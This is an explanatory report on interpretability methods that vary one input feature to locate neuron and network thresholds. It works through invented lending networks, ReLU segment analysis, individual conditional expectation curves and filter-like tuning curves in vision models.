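# Probing neurons one input feature at a time to explain thresholds in neural networks

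## Neurons, thresholds and two ways of explaining a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple computing elements called neurons. Training automatically sets the numbers that connect the neurons, and the finished network comes with no explanation of why a given input leads to a given output. Many networks change their output abruptly when one feature of the input passes a certain value, called a threshold, and people want to know why. One way to explain a threshold is to vary that feature alone, record how individual neurons respond, and work out which of them produce the change.

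Suppose a network reads a mortgage application and outputs either approval or refusal, and only the applicant's credit score changes. At 550 the output is refusal and at 700 it is approval, so it flips somewhere in between. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested a language model on synthetic applications of this sort. The average margin between the two answers was negative at low scores and began to climb at a score of about 600, and the approval rate climbed with it. These averages cover applicants with different incomes and loans, so we would expect a gradual rise even if each application flips sharply at its own threshold.

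### What a neuron computes

A neuron receives several numbers, x₁ to xₙ, from the input or from the previous layer. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias, b) and applies an activation function f:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

a = f(z)

Here z is the pre-activation and a is the activation, the number the neuron passes on. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* gives the same formula and defines a hidden layer as any layer between the first and the last.

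Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small example without a bias. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The products sum to 0.666, and because the activation function in the example leaves positive numbers alone, the neuron passes on 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has only negative weights. Its sum comes to about −3.02, and it passes on zero. (In convolutional networks, which mostly process images, many researchers use "neuron" for a filter whose output is a whole map across the image. Here it always means a unit with a single number as its output.)

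What it means for a neuron to "switch on" depends on f. Three functions cover most of what follows:

| Pre-activation z | Step | Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | ReLU, max(0, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 4 |

A neuron with a step function literally switches on. The textbook chapter *Some Basic Principles of Neural Computation* defines the output as 1 if the summed input exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Equivalently, we can add a bias of −θ to the summed input and compare the result with zero, as in the table.

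A sigmoid has no exact point at which it switches on. Its output is 0.5 at z = 0, where the curve is steepest, and according to the same chapter the function is almost a straight line around zero. The neuron is usually said to switch on at this halfway point, but how meaningful that is depends on the weights. For the output to go from 0.1 to 0.9, the pre-activation has to rise by about 4.4. If the weight on the credit score is 0.1 per point, that takes 44 points, and the neuron behaves much like a switch. If the weight is 0.01, it takes 440 points, more than the whole range from 500 to 850, so it would be misleading to speak of a threshold.

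The ReLU (rectified linear unit) has an exact switching point at z = 0, below which it outputs zero. Above that point its output grows from zero, so it is still tiny just past the switching point, and z may have to increase a good deal more before the neuron makes any difference downstream.

### The neuron's threshold and the network's

Older texts use "threshold" for θ, a limit on the summed input. Here, a neuron threshold is the value of the varied input at which the neuron switches on or off, with the other inputs held at stated values. An experimenter can read this value off more directly than θ. The network threshold is the value of the varied input at which the final answer changes. Neuron and network thresholds rarely coincide, and a small invented network can show why.

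Let the network take a credit score s and monthly debt payments d, in thousands of dollars. It has two hidden ReLU neurons:

- Neuron A: z = 0.01s − 0.5d − 5
- Neuron B: z = 0.01s − 7

The output is approval when the two activations add up to more than 0.7.

With d held at 1, neuron A switches on when the score reaches 550, but the network doesn't switch to approval until 620, when A's activation reaches 0.7. Neuron B switches on at 700, 80 points after the answer has changed. This single series of inputs gives two neuron thresholds and one network threshold, all different. With d held at 2, neuron A switches on at 600 and the network switches to approval at 670, while B still switches on at 700. A threshold therefore means little without the baseline, the values at which the other inputs were held.

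Trained networks behave in the same way. In *Representing the Input Space at the Hidden Units*, Gunay (2000) describes how each hidden neuron divides the inputs along a boundary that its bias shifts. With two inputs and a sigmoid, the boundary is a line. Gunay plots each hidden neuron's activation across the full range of the inputs but leaves out the output layer, because the final boundary is different for each output.

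### What "input feature" means

An input feature is a property of the input that the experimenter can set, such as a column in a table of applicants, the angle of a line in an image or a number in a prompt. In the invented network, the credit score is one of the x's in the formula. A language model instead receives the score as characters in a sentence and converts them into long lists of numbers, in which no single number is the credit score. The score is still an input feature, because the experimenter can change it in the text, for example from 600 to 610.

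In this field, the word "feature" can also mean something inside the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) starts from properties of the input that researchers had seen neurons respond to, then discusses three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any human-understandable concept present in it, or any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. All three define features as properties of the input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds the condition that the network's activations must encode the property. Under that definition, the word "dog" may give rise to the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

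The word "feature" can also refer to the encoding rather than the thing it encodes. A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a property that many neurons jointly represent can correspond to a direction in that space. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes input features as corresponding to directions in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "feature" for the encoding itself, a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the word now covers individual neurons, directions, elements of learned dictionaries and components of circuits, which the paper attributes to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

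That disagreement matters for studying single neurons because if a network spreads a property over many neurons, no single one will show it cleanly. To keep the terms distinct, "input feature" in this report means only what the experimenter sets, and anything inside the network is called a neuron, activation or direction.

### Two ways to explain the flip

Black-box analysis can explain the lending network's threshold without examining its internals, by fitting a rule to the network's answers on a set of applications. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* used a regression to relate the model's approvals and decision margins to the credit score and to whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White, controlling for income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and location.

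A black-box study can also vary one feature at a time and produce detailed findings about thresholds without access to any neurons. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave language models a short loan scenario with credit scores from 500 to 850 and described the applicant as either Black or white. In its plotted curves, approval confidence was considerably higher for Black applicants at scores below 600, although their recommended interest rates were also generally higher. The gap in confidence closed from about 650.

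A mechanistic explanation accounts for the same behaviour by describing what each part of the network does and how the parts combine. The field that looks for such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability, and *A Practical Review* compares its work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Recording from neurons does not by itself give a mechanistic explanation. In the invented network, neuron B has a clear threshold at 700 but plays no part in the flip at 620 or at 670. To find out whether a neuron in a real network plays a part in a flip, researchers have to intervene by removing the neuron's contribution or replacing its activation with one from another input.

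The invented network also shows how the two kinds of explanation can lead to different predictions. Suppose that every recorded applicant had debt payments of 1,000 dollars. The black-box rule "approve above 620" fits the record without error, and so does the mechanistic account, in which neuron A weighs the score against the debt payments and the decision changes once A's activation passes 0.7. For a new applicant with a score of 640 and payments of 2,000 dollars, the rule predicts approval, but the mechanistic account correctly predicts refusal. An analyst who had also recorded applicants with other debt payments could have fitted a better rule.

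Such an applicant is an out-of-distribution input, one that differs systematically from the inputs used to build the explanation. The disputed claim is that mechanistic explanations hold up better on such inputs than correlations between inputs and outputs do. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) make a recent version of this claim in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their tasks, a language model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds, so there are two thresholds, and one of their changes is to replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. They argue that when the inputs shift in this way, the internal variables that cause the model's answers predict more reliably whether those answers will be correct. Their claim is narrower than the general one because it concerns only the correctness of answers, and because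 some of the predictors they compare against also use the network's internals, without regard to what those internals cause.

### Where the method comes from

Varying one property of a stimulus while recording from a single cell is a much older method than language models. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from several hundred cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and studied 45 of them thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. For one cell, they projected a narrow slit of light, one degree by eight degrees, and rotated it in steps around a fixed centre. The cell did not respond to a horizontal slit. As the slit approached the vertical, the cell began to respond, and its response rose quickly to a maximum.

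They also explained the cell's response in terms of parts. Light on a narrow vertical strip excited the cell, and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. A vertical slit of light covered only the strip, while a horizontal one covered a little of the strip and more of its surroundings, so the excitation and inhibition cancelled. These two effects resemble positive and negative weights in a sum.

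Neuroscientists call the resulting graph a tuning curve. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define it as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against a property of the stimulus. For an artificial neuron, the response curve plots activation instead of firing rate. Researchers have long argued over which part of the curve matters, the peak or the steep flank, and Butts and Goldman conclude that it depends on noise. When a neuron's responses vary little from one presentation to the next, it best distinguishes stimuli near the flank, and when they vary a lot, it best distinguishes stimuli at the peak. An artificial neuron with fixed weights normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same input, which is some reason for a study of thresholds to look at the flank.

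When a stimulus has several features, testing one requires holding the others constant. *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* does this in a simulated network with three stimulus features, varying one from −5 to 5 while keeping the other two at 1.6, with 100 one-second trials at each value.

Connectionist psychologists, who used neural networks as models of thought, had a different reason to study hidden neurons. By the early 1990s, critics were attacking them for building models that they could not explain. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, quote one critic, McCloskey, as saying that such networks should not count as theories of human cognition at all. They also quote two sympathisers who admitted that a look inside reveals only "a big pile of goo". Several groups tried to explain their networks better. Some,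 as in *Analyzing Cross-Connected Networks*, analysed how much each hidden neuron contributed to each output. Dawson and Medler "wiretapped" their hidden neurons by showing a trained network all its training examples again and recording each neuron's activity. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, likens this step to recording from single cells in a brain.

Their network received 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms, each with 21 features, and learned to output 1 for edible and 0 for inedible without error, using four hidden neurons. One of these neurons was strongly active for mushrooms with a foul odour. Of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, 4,064 produced almost no activity in any of the four, so the network mostly classified a mushroom as edible when it detected no sign of poison. The other 144 strongly activated one neuron that some poisonous mushrooms also strongly activated, and the network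 distinguished the two groups by combining that neuron with another.

Dawson and Medler arrived at this by using density plots to sort the mushrooms into bands according to how active they made each neuron, then listing the features that the mushrooms in each band shared. The lists could be long. The mushrooms in one band shared their gill attachment, gill size, stalk shape, veil colour and number of rings, among other things. Such a list doesn't show which of these features the neuron depended on and which merely occurred together in that collection of mushrooms. Finding that out requires changing a single feature while keeping the rest fixed.

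## How to sweep one feature and find a neuron's threshold

A sweep is a series of inputs in which one feature takes many values while all the others stay fixed. The experimenter picks a neuron, a feature, a range, a step size and a baseline. They run the inputs through the network and record the neuron's pre-activation and activation for each one. The activations give the neuron's response curve for that baseline. The experimenter repeats the sweep from other baselines because the threshold may change with the baseline, as it did in the invented lending network.

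### Choosing what to vary and what to record

A single sweep can produce a response curve for every neuron, because the network computes all of them each time it processes an input. The experimenter can then decide which to study. First-layer neurons have the simplest curves because they receive the input features directly. Neurons in later layers have more complicated curves but are closer to the output that needs explaining. In a large network, some neurons will switch near the network's threshold by coincidence, so a match is only a reason to test a neuron further.

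The experimenter should be able to change the feature without changing anything else that affects the neuron. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, faced this problem when searching for the images that most strongly activated a neuron. Neurons often respond to contrast as well as pattern, so they could have found such images simply by raising the contrast. To prevent this, Tsai and Cox gave every image the same overall energy. A sweep has a similar problem if rotating a bar also makes it cover more pixels, because the curve then mixes the effects of angle and brightness.

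The range should extend well beyond the network threshold on both sides. In the lending network, with debt payments at 1,000 dollars, the answer changes at a credit score of 620. A sweep from 600 to 650 would include that score but miss the thresholds of neuron A (550), which would be on throughout, and neuron B (700), which would be off throughout. There is little point in sweeping far beyond the values in the training data, where the curve only describes how the network extrapolates.

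The step size determines how precisely a sweep locates a threshold and how much it can miss. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) studied a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid another. They varied the distance of an aircraft approaching head-on. When they sampled a limited number of distances, the network always advised a weak left turn over one stretch, but an exact calculation found a region of strong left turns inside it. They note that it isn't clear in practice how dense the sampling would need to be. Their example concerns a network's output, but a coarse sweep can miss a neuron's switching points in the same way.

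A real case is usually a safer baseline than a set of averages, because an applicant with the average income, loan and debt may resemble nobody in the data. Several real cases are better than one. Tsai and Cox repeated their searches from up to 20 random starting images, partly to make the results more robust and partly to sample the range of solutions, and both reasons apply to baselines too.

The pre-activation is worth recording because it shows how close a ReLU neuron is to switching on, whereas the activation is zero whether the pre-activation is −0.1 or −10. The threshold is where the pre-activation crosses zero. The activation is also worth recording because the neuron affects the network's answer only through it.

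### The threshold of a first-layer neuron

An experimenter who can read the weights of a first-layer neuron can calculate its threshold without running a sweep. Let xₖ be the swept feature. The pre-activation splits into a part that changes during the sweep and a part that doesn't:

z = wₖxₖ + (b + the sum of wⱼxⱼ over all the other features)

Setting z to zero, the switching point of a ReLU and the halfway point of a sigmoid, and solving for xₖ gives the threshold:

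xₖ* = −(b + the sum of wⱼxⱼ over all the other features) / wₖ

If we sweep x₁ in a neuron with z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1 and hold x₃ at 1, the third feature and the bias together contribute −0.5 to z.

- With x₂ = 0.2, the threshold is −(−0.5 − 0.6)/2 = 0.55.
- With x₂ = 0.4, it is −(−0.5 − 1.2)/2 = 0.85.

Each unit increase in another feature xⱼ moves the threshold by −wⱼ/wₖ. For x₂ this is 3/2, so raising x₂ by 0.2 moves the threshold by 0.3. If x₁ can only range from 0 to 1, the threshold leaves that range once x₂ exceeds 0.5. The activation then stays at zero for the whole sweep, and the neuron appears not to depend on x₁. Recording the pre-activation as well prevents this mistake, because it still rises by 2 for every unit of x₁.

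If wₖ is positive, the neuron switches on as the feature rises, and if wₖ is negative, it switches off. If wₖ is zero, the neuron has no threshold for that feature. A first-layer neuron can switch at most once in a sweep because z is a linear function of xₖ. For a network with a single input, the formula reduces to −b/w, the form Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) give in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*.

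An experimenter who can record the neuron's pre-activation z but can't read its weights can find the threshold from just two recordings, one at each end of the sweep. Because z changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero at a fraction −z_start/(z_end − z_start) of the way along. With x₂ = 0.2 and x₁ running from 0 to 1, z goes from −1.1 to 0.9, so the fraction is 1.1/2 = 0.55, as before.

Sotoudeh and Thakur use this rule for any straight line through the inputs, including lines along which several features change together. Their illustration is a small lending network with two ReLU neurons, which output an approval score and a premium:

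- Approval score: z = −1.7 × age + income + 3
- Premium: z = 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3

In one example, a person's income rises steadily from $30,000 to $50,000 between the ages of 20 and 30. The approval neuron's pre-activation rises from −1 to 2, so the neuron switches on a third of the way along, at about 23 years and 4 months. The premium neuron's pre-activation falls from 4 to −2, so that neuron switches off two thirds of the way along. If age is swept alone, with income held at $30,000, the approval neuron switches off at 19.4 years and the premium neuron switches on at 18, so neither switches between 20 and 30. A threshold found along a realistic path therefore can't be used as a single-feature threshold, or vice versa.

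### Why deeper neurons can switch several times

Suppose the invented lending network had a second hidden layer with a neuron C, which receives the activations of A and B instead of the input features:

- Neuron C: z = (activation of A) − 3 × (activation of B) − 0.5

With debt payments at 1,000 dollars, a sweep of the credit score gives these values:

| Credit score | Activation of A | Activation of B | Pre-activation of C | Activation of C |
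|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 650 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 700 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 750 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

C's pre-activation is flat until A switches on at 550. It then rises by 0.01 per point until B switches on at 700, after which it falls by 0.02 per point. C switches only where its pre-activation crosses zero, so it switches on at 600 and off at 750. At 550 and 700, where the earlier neurons switch, only the slope of C's pre-activation changes. More neurons can produce more switches. If a third first-layer neuron switched on at 800, with z = 0.01s − 8, and fed into C with a weight of 6, C would switch on again at 825.

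Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that, as long as no earlier neuron switches on or off, every hidden neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. A ReLU in effect multiplies its pre-activation by 1 when it is on and by 0 when it is off. While these multipliers stay fixed, we can substitute each layer's formula into the next until only the input features remain. Sweeping one feature through a ReLU network therefore gives a piecewise-linear curve, with straight segments joined at corners.

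For neuron C, with credit score s and debt payments d in thousands of dollars, the substitution gives:

- A on, B off: z = 0.01s − 0.5d − 5.5
- A on, B on: z = −0.02s − 0.5d + 15.5

The first-layer formula now works on each segment separately. It gives a threshold of 550 + 50d for switching on and 775 − 25d for switching off, as long as each result lies within its own segment. With d = 1 these are 600 and 750, as in the table, and with d = 2 they are 650 and 725. At d = 3 they meet at 700, and for applicants with higher debt payments C never switches on, so the same neuron can have two thresholds or none depending on the baseline.

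Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, describe the same fact geometrically. They define a neuron's boundary as the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. With two input features, a first-layer neuron's boundary is a straight line. They prove that, apart from exceptional networks, a deeper neuron's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. On a chart of credit score against debt payments, C's boundary is two straight lines that meet at a score of 700 and payments of 3,000 dollars, a point on B's boundary. Sweeping the credit score traces a line straight across this chart, and C switches wherever that line crosses C's boundary.

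The widths of the earlier layers limit how many times a neuron can switch during a sweep. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the number of straight segments in a ReLU network's output along any line. The limit is found by adding one to the width of each hidden layer and multiplying the results. It also applies to a neuron's pre-activation, which is in effect the output of the layers before it. C comes after a single layer of two neurons, so its pre-activation can have at most three segments, and it has all three. A neuron that comes after three layers of ten could have up to 1,331 segments, and its pre-activation could cross zero once on each.

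Some networks have very many segments. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with one input and four neurons per layer, in which each added layer quadruples the number of segments. Typical networks have far fewer. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the average number along a line grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

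Kogan and colleagues report that in very wide networks with one input and random weights, the pre-activation of a neuron beyond the first layer crosses zero once on average over the whole number line. The average is lower over a limited range. For example, their formula gives an average of 0.5 zero crossings for a second-layer neuron as the input goes from −1 to 1, if the biases have a standard deviation of 1. Individual neurons may still never switch, or may switch repeatedly. These averages describe networks before training, so they are only a rough guide for a trained network.

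### Locating the switching points

If the pre-activation is negative at one value in the sweep and positive at the next, the neuron must have switched in between. To narrow the gap by bisection, the experimenter runs the network at the midpoint, keeps the half where the sign changes, and repeats. Each run halves the gap, so ten runs shrink a 10-point gap to about 0.01 points. Bisection doesn't require the weights, and it works with any of the activation functions in the first section. If the feature is a credit score written into a prompt, bisection ends at two neighbouring whole numbers.

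Bisection can't start without a change of sign, however, and a sweep can miss one if the neuron switches on and off again within one step. With debt payments of 2,800 dollars, neuron C is on only between scores of 690 and 705. A sweep in steps of 40 might include 640, 680 and 720, where C's activation is zero. The pre-activations at those scores are −0.5, −0.1 and −0.3, which don't lie on one straight line, so the pre-activation must have a corner somewhere between 640 and 720. Running more values in that range would reveal the peak of 0.1 at 700.

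Rolnick and Körding use this comparison of slopes to solve a harder problem, reconstructing a network's weights from its outputs alone. Their search takes three neighbouring points on a line and compares the slopes on either side of the middle one. It drops the middle point if the slopes match and adds new points on both sides if they differ, so the points close in on the corners of the output. An experimenter who can record pre-activations can apply the same check directly to each neuron's curve.

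With access to the weights of a ReLU network, there is no need to guess a step size. Qi and colleagues describe a procedure that finds every switching point along a line exactly:

1. Treat the whole range as a single interval.
2. Write each first-layer pre-activation as a straight line over that interval, solve for its zero, and split the interval at every zero that falls inside it.
3. Do the same for the next layer on each of the smaller intervals, and continue through the last hidden layer.

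This works because no earlier neuron switches within an interval, so each pre-activation can cross zero at most once there. For the three-neuron lending network at d = 1, the first layer splits the range 500 to 850 at 550 and 700, and the second layer adds splits at 600 and 750. These four values are the thresholds of A, B and C.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, ExactLine, follows the same layer-by-layer logic and also handles convolutional networks. In the worst case, the number of intervals grows exponentially with the number of layers. In their tests, though, most ReLU neurons didn't switch along the lines used, and the method often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Exact methods like this depend on straight segments, but sigmoid networks have curved responses, and so do language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. A fine sweep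 followed by bisection is more practical for these networks.

### One curve per baseline, or an average

Repeating a sweep from many baselines produces a family of curves, which the experimenter can either draw separately or average. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, compare the two for a model's output. Their individual conditional expectation plots take each observation in a data set as a baseline and draw one curve for it. Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of those curves. To apply both to a hidden neuron, we replace the model's output with the neuron's activation a. For a value v of the swept feature and baselines c₁ to c_N:

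- Individual curve for baseline i: aᵢ(v) = a(v, cᵢ)
- Average curve: ā(v) = (a₁(v) + a₂(v) + … + a_N(v)) / N

Both require the same runs. Using 200 applicants as baselines and credit scores from 500 to 850 in steps of 10 takes 7,200 runs.

Individual curves are better than their average for finding thresholds. The neuron from the worked example switches on at 0.55 for one baseline and 0.85 for the other. If it is a ReLU, the average activation starts to rise at 0.55 and becomes steeper at 0.85. The average pre-activation crosses zero at 0.70, which isn't the threshold for either baseline. If the neuron has a step function, the average activation is 0 below both thresholds, 0.5 between them, and 1 above both. With hundreds of baselines, these steps blend into a gentle slope. The average can also be flat if the neuron responds in opposite directions from different baselines. The average is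 still useful for measuring the neuron's mean activation across a population at each value of the feature.

Individual curves also show whether the feature has the same effect from every baseline. If it does, as Goldstein and colleagues explain, the curves are copies of one another, shifted up or down. This is always true of a first-layer neuron's pre-activation curves, because their slope is wₖ whatever the baseline. Its activation curves generally differ in shape, because the ReLU cuts each of them off at a different point. So comparing the pre-activation curves shows whether earlier neurons are changing the feature's effect. In neuron C, they are. Between scores of 550 and 600, its pre-activation rises by 0.01 per point when debt payments are 1,000 dollars but stays flat when payments are 2,000 dollars.

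Goldstein and colleagues suggest several ways to make the plots easier to read. One is to subtract each curve's value at one end of the range, so that all the curves start from the same point and differences in shape stand out. Another is to mark the observation's actual value on each curve, which shows how far the rest of the curve departs from the data. They also colour the curves by a second feature. In a model of Boston house prices, the predicted price rose with the age of the homes in areas where homes had many rooms, and fell with age where they had few. Colouring a neuron's curves this way can show which other features move its threshold.

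With a large data set, the curves cover one another. *SpICE* (2023) says this is a particular problem for individual curves, which are meant to show differences between observations, and that the usual remedies, such as making the marks transparent, don't suit lines. Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of their 1,000 curves in one figure. An experimenter interested only in thresholds can reduce each curve to its switching points and plot those against another feature. For neuron C, the points where it switches on would form a straight line that rises by 50 points of credit score for every 1,000 dollars of debt payments.

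### A recent protocol from vision research

In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice from videos recorded as the animals moved freely. They compared eight designs for the part of the network that processes images, training each from three random starts. In every design, that part ends in 108 units, and the researchers measured each unit's response curve.

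Their stimuli were gratings, striped patterns whose brightness varies as a sine wave. A grating has four features that an experimenter can set: the orientation of the stripes, their spatial frequency (how closely they are packed), their phase (where the light and dark bands fall) and their contrast. Lima and colleagues derived the curves in a set order:

| Order | Swept feature | Values | Other features |
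|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orientation | 16, evenly spaced over 180 degrees | Average over all frequencies and phases, full contrast |
| 2 | Spatial frequency | 8, from 0.01 to 0.32 cycles per pixel | The unit's preferred orientation, average over phases, full contrast |
| 3 | Phase | 16, evenly spaced over one cycle | The unit's preferred orientation and frequency, full contrast |
| 4 | Contrast | 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64 and 1 | The unit's preferred orientation and frequency, average over phases |

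The first three sets of curves come from a single grid of 2,048 images, one for every combination of orientation, frequency and phase. The contrast curves needed new images, because each unit had its own preferred stripes. Finding those stripes first makes sense if a unit responds only to certain stripes, since it would barely respond to a contrast sweep with the wrong ones. However, an error in the first step carries over into the rest. If a unit prefers one orientation for wide stripes and another for narrow ones, averaging over frequencies gives a single compromise, which the later sweeps use as their baseline. Each unit also has only one contrast curve, so the protocol cannot show how its response to contrast changes with orientation.

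Most of the contrast values are at the low end. Each value from 0.04 to 0.64 is double the one before it, so the steps are only 0.02 wide near zero but 0.32 wide between 0.32 and 0.64. The units can output negative numbers, and zero is not a natural switching point for them as it is for a ReLU. Lima and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each unit's responses and recorded the contrast at which the response had completed half its change, like the midpoint of a sigmoid. They accepted any fit that accounted for at least a tenth of the variation in the responses, a criterion they call loose, so some midpoints may be imprecise.

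Across the eight designs, the typical midpoint correlated at 0.83 with how well a simple classifier could detect a briefly flashed target from the network's activations. Those activations came from a later layer than the 108 units, and Lima and colleagues describe their comparisons between designs as associational rather than causal.

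## How to read a response curve as a filter

A response curve shows which values of a feature make a neuron active, so researchers often describe the neuron as a filter. For example, when debt payments are 1,000 dollars, neuron C in the invented lending network is active only for credit scores between 600 and 750. It lets those scores through and blocks the rest. To read a curve this way, we identify its shape and then summarize it with a few numbers, such as the feature value where it rises and the width of its peak.

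### Two meanings of "filter"

A filter-like response is a response curve that is high for some values of a feature and near zero for the rest. It is different from a filter in a convolutional network, which is a small grid of weights. The network slides this grid across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position.

Suppose each row of a 3×3 filter contains the weights −1, 2 and −1, and the image is a bright bar, three pixels long, through the centre. A vertical bar covers the three middle weights and gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal bar gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and so does a bar along either diagonal. The response curve for orientation is therefore high for vertical bars and zero for the other three orientations, much like that of the cat cell that Hubel and Wiesel recorded.

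If we change all nine weights to 1, every bar gives a response of 3, so the response curve is flat. The grid is still a convolutional filter, but it doesn't filter by orientation. Neuron C has a filter-like response without convolution. From here on, "filter" refers to the shape of a response curve.

### The common shapes

Most response curves resemble one of these:

| Shape | Activation as the feature rises | Useful numbers |
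|---|---|---|
| On above a value | Low, then high | Midpoint and slope |
| On below a value | High, then low | Midpoint and slope |
| Band | Low, high, then low again | Preferred value, width, slope on each side |
| Periodic | Peaks at regular intervals | Distance between peaks, position of one peak, width |
| Several peaks | Peaks at irregular intervals | Position, height and width of each peak |

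The midpoint is the feature value at which the activation is halfway between its low and high levels. The midpoint works well for a sigmoid, which levels off at both ends. A ReLU neuron has no upper level, so its midpoint depends on where the sweep stops. With debt payments at 1,000 dollars, neuron A reaches an activation of 3 at a score of 850, so a sweep that stops there puts the midpoint at 700. If the sweep stops at 750, the midpoint is 650. The threshold is 550 in both cases, so for a ReLU it is better to report the threshold and the slope above it.

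The slope is how much the activation changes per unit of the feature, usually measured at the steepest point. The preferred value is the feature value that gives the highest activation, and the width is normally the distance between the two feature values where the activation is half its peak. Neuron C's activation peaks at 1.0 for a score of 700 and is 0.5 at 650 and 725, so its preferred value is 700 and its width is 75 points. Its activation rises by 0.01 per point before the peak and falls by 0.02 per point after it, so no single slope describes the curve.

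The range of the sweep can change the apparent shape of the curve. If we sweep neuron C only from 500 to 700, it looks like a neuron that turns on above 600. The feature can also cause the shape. A striped pattern looks the same when turned 180 degrees, so every neuron's response to its orientation repeats every 180 degrees. A periodic response tells us more about the neuron when the feature doesn't repeat. For example, some language models have neurons that respond to numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by a fixed number.

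### How two thresholds make a band

A network can build a band from two neurons that each switch on once. Suppose that x runs from 0 to 1, one sigmoid neuron switches on around 0.3, and another switches on around 0.7. A later neuron adds the activation of one and subtracts the activation of the other:

band(x) = σ(20(x − 0.3)) − σ(20(x − 0.7)), where σ is the sigmoid function

| x | Sigmoid centred at 0.3 | Sigmoid centred at 0.7 | Difference |
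|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Below 0.3 both neurons are nearly off, so their difference is small. Between 0.3 and 0.7 only one is on. Above 0.7 both are on and cancel. Without the neuron that switches on at 0.7, the response would stay high all the way to 1.

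The 20 in these sigmoids is the multiplier inside the function. It is often called the slope, but the actual slope at each midpoint is a quarter of it, or 5 per unit of x. The activation goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 0.22 units of x, so the edges of the band are gradual. At x = 0.2, outside the band, the response is still 0.12.

The width at half the peak is about 0.41, close to the distance of 0.4 between the two thresholds. The width no longer matches this distance when the thresholds are close together. With the same steepness but thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55, the neurons overlap so much that the peak falls to 0.46, and the width is about 0.19, almost twice the distance between the thresholds. A narrow band with gradual edges is therefore a poor guide to where the earlier neurons switch.

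ReLU neurons need unequal weights to make a band. If two ReLU neurons rise at the same rate and we subtract the second to switch on from the first, the difference rises until the second switches on and then stays level. Neuron C's response falls after its peak because its weight of −3 on neuron B more than cancels the continued rise of neuron A.

### Neurons that respond to curves

Some of the most carefully measured filter-like responses come from InceptionV1, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. One of its middle layers contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines. In 2020, researchers reported how these curve detectors respond to photographs and drawings. Each detector is a convolutional filter, but it gives a single number for an image patch the size of the area it covers.

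The researchers rotated photographs of curves and recorded the responses of all ten neurons. Each neuron's response was roughly bell-shaped around a preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose. Together they covered the full circle except for two gaps, which neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill.

Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so the researchers also drew curves of their own. This let them vary orientation and curvature separately, in effect sweeping two features at once. The drawings raised the activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect on them.

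Tighter curves activated a curve detector over a wider range of orientations, because a tight curve itself contains more orientations. The width of its response to orientation is therefore meaningful only at a stated curvature, just as neuron C's thresholds are meaningful only at a stated level of debt payments.

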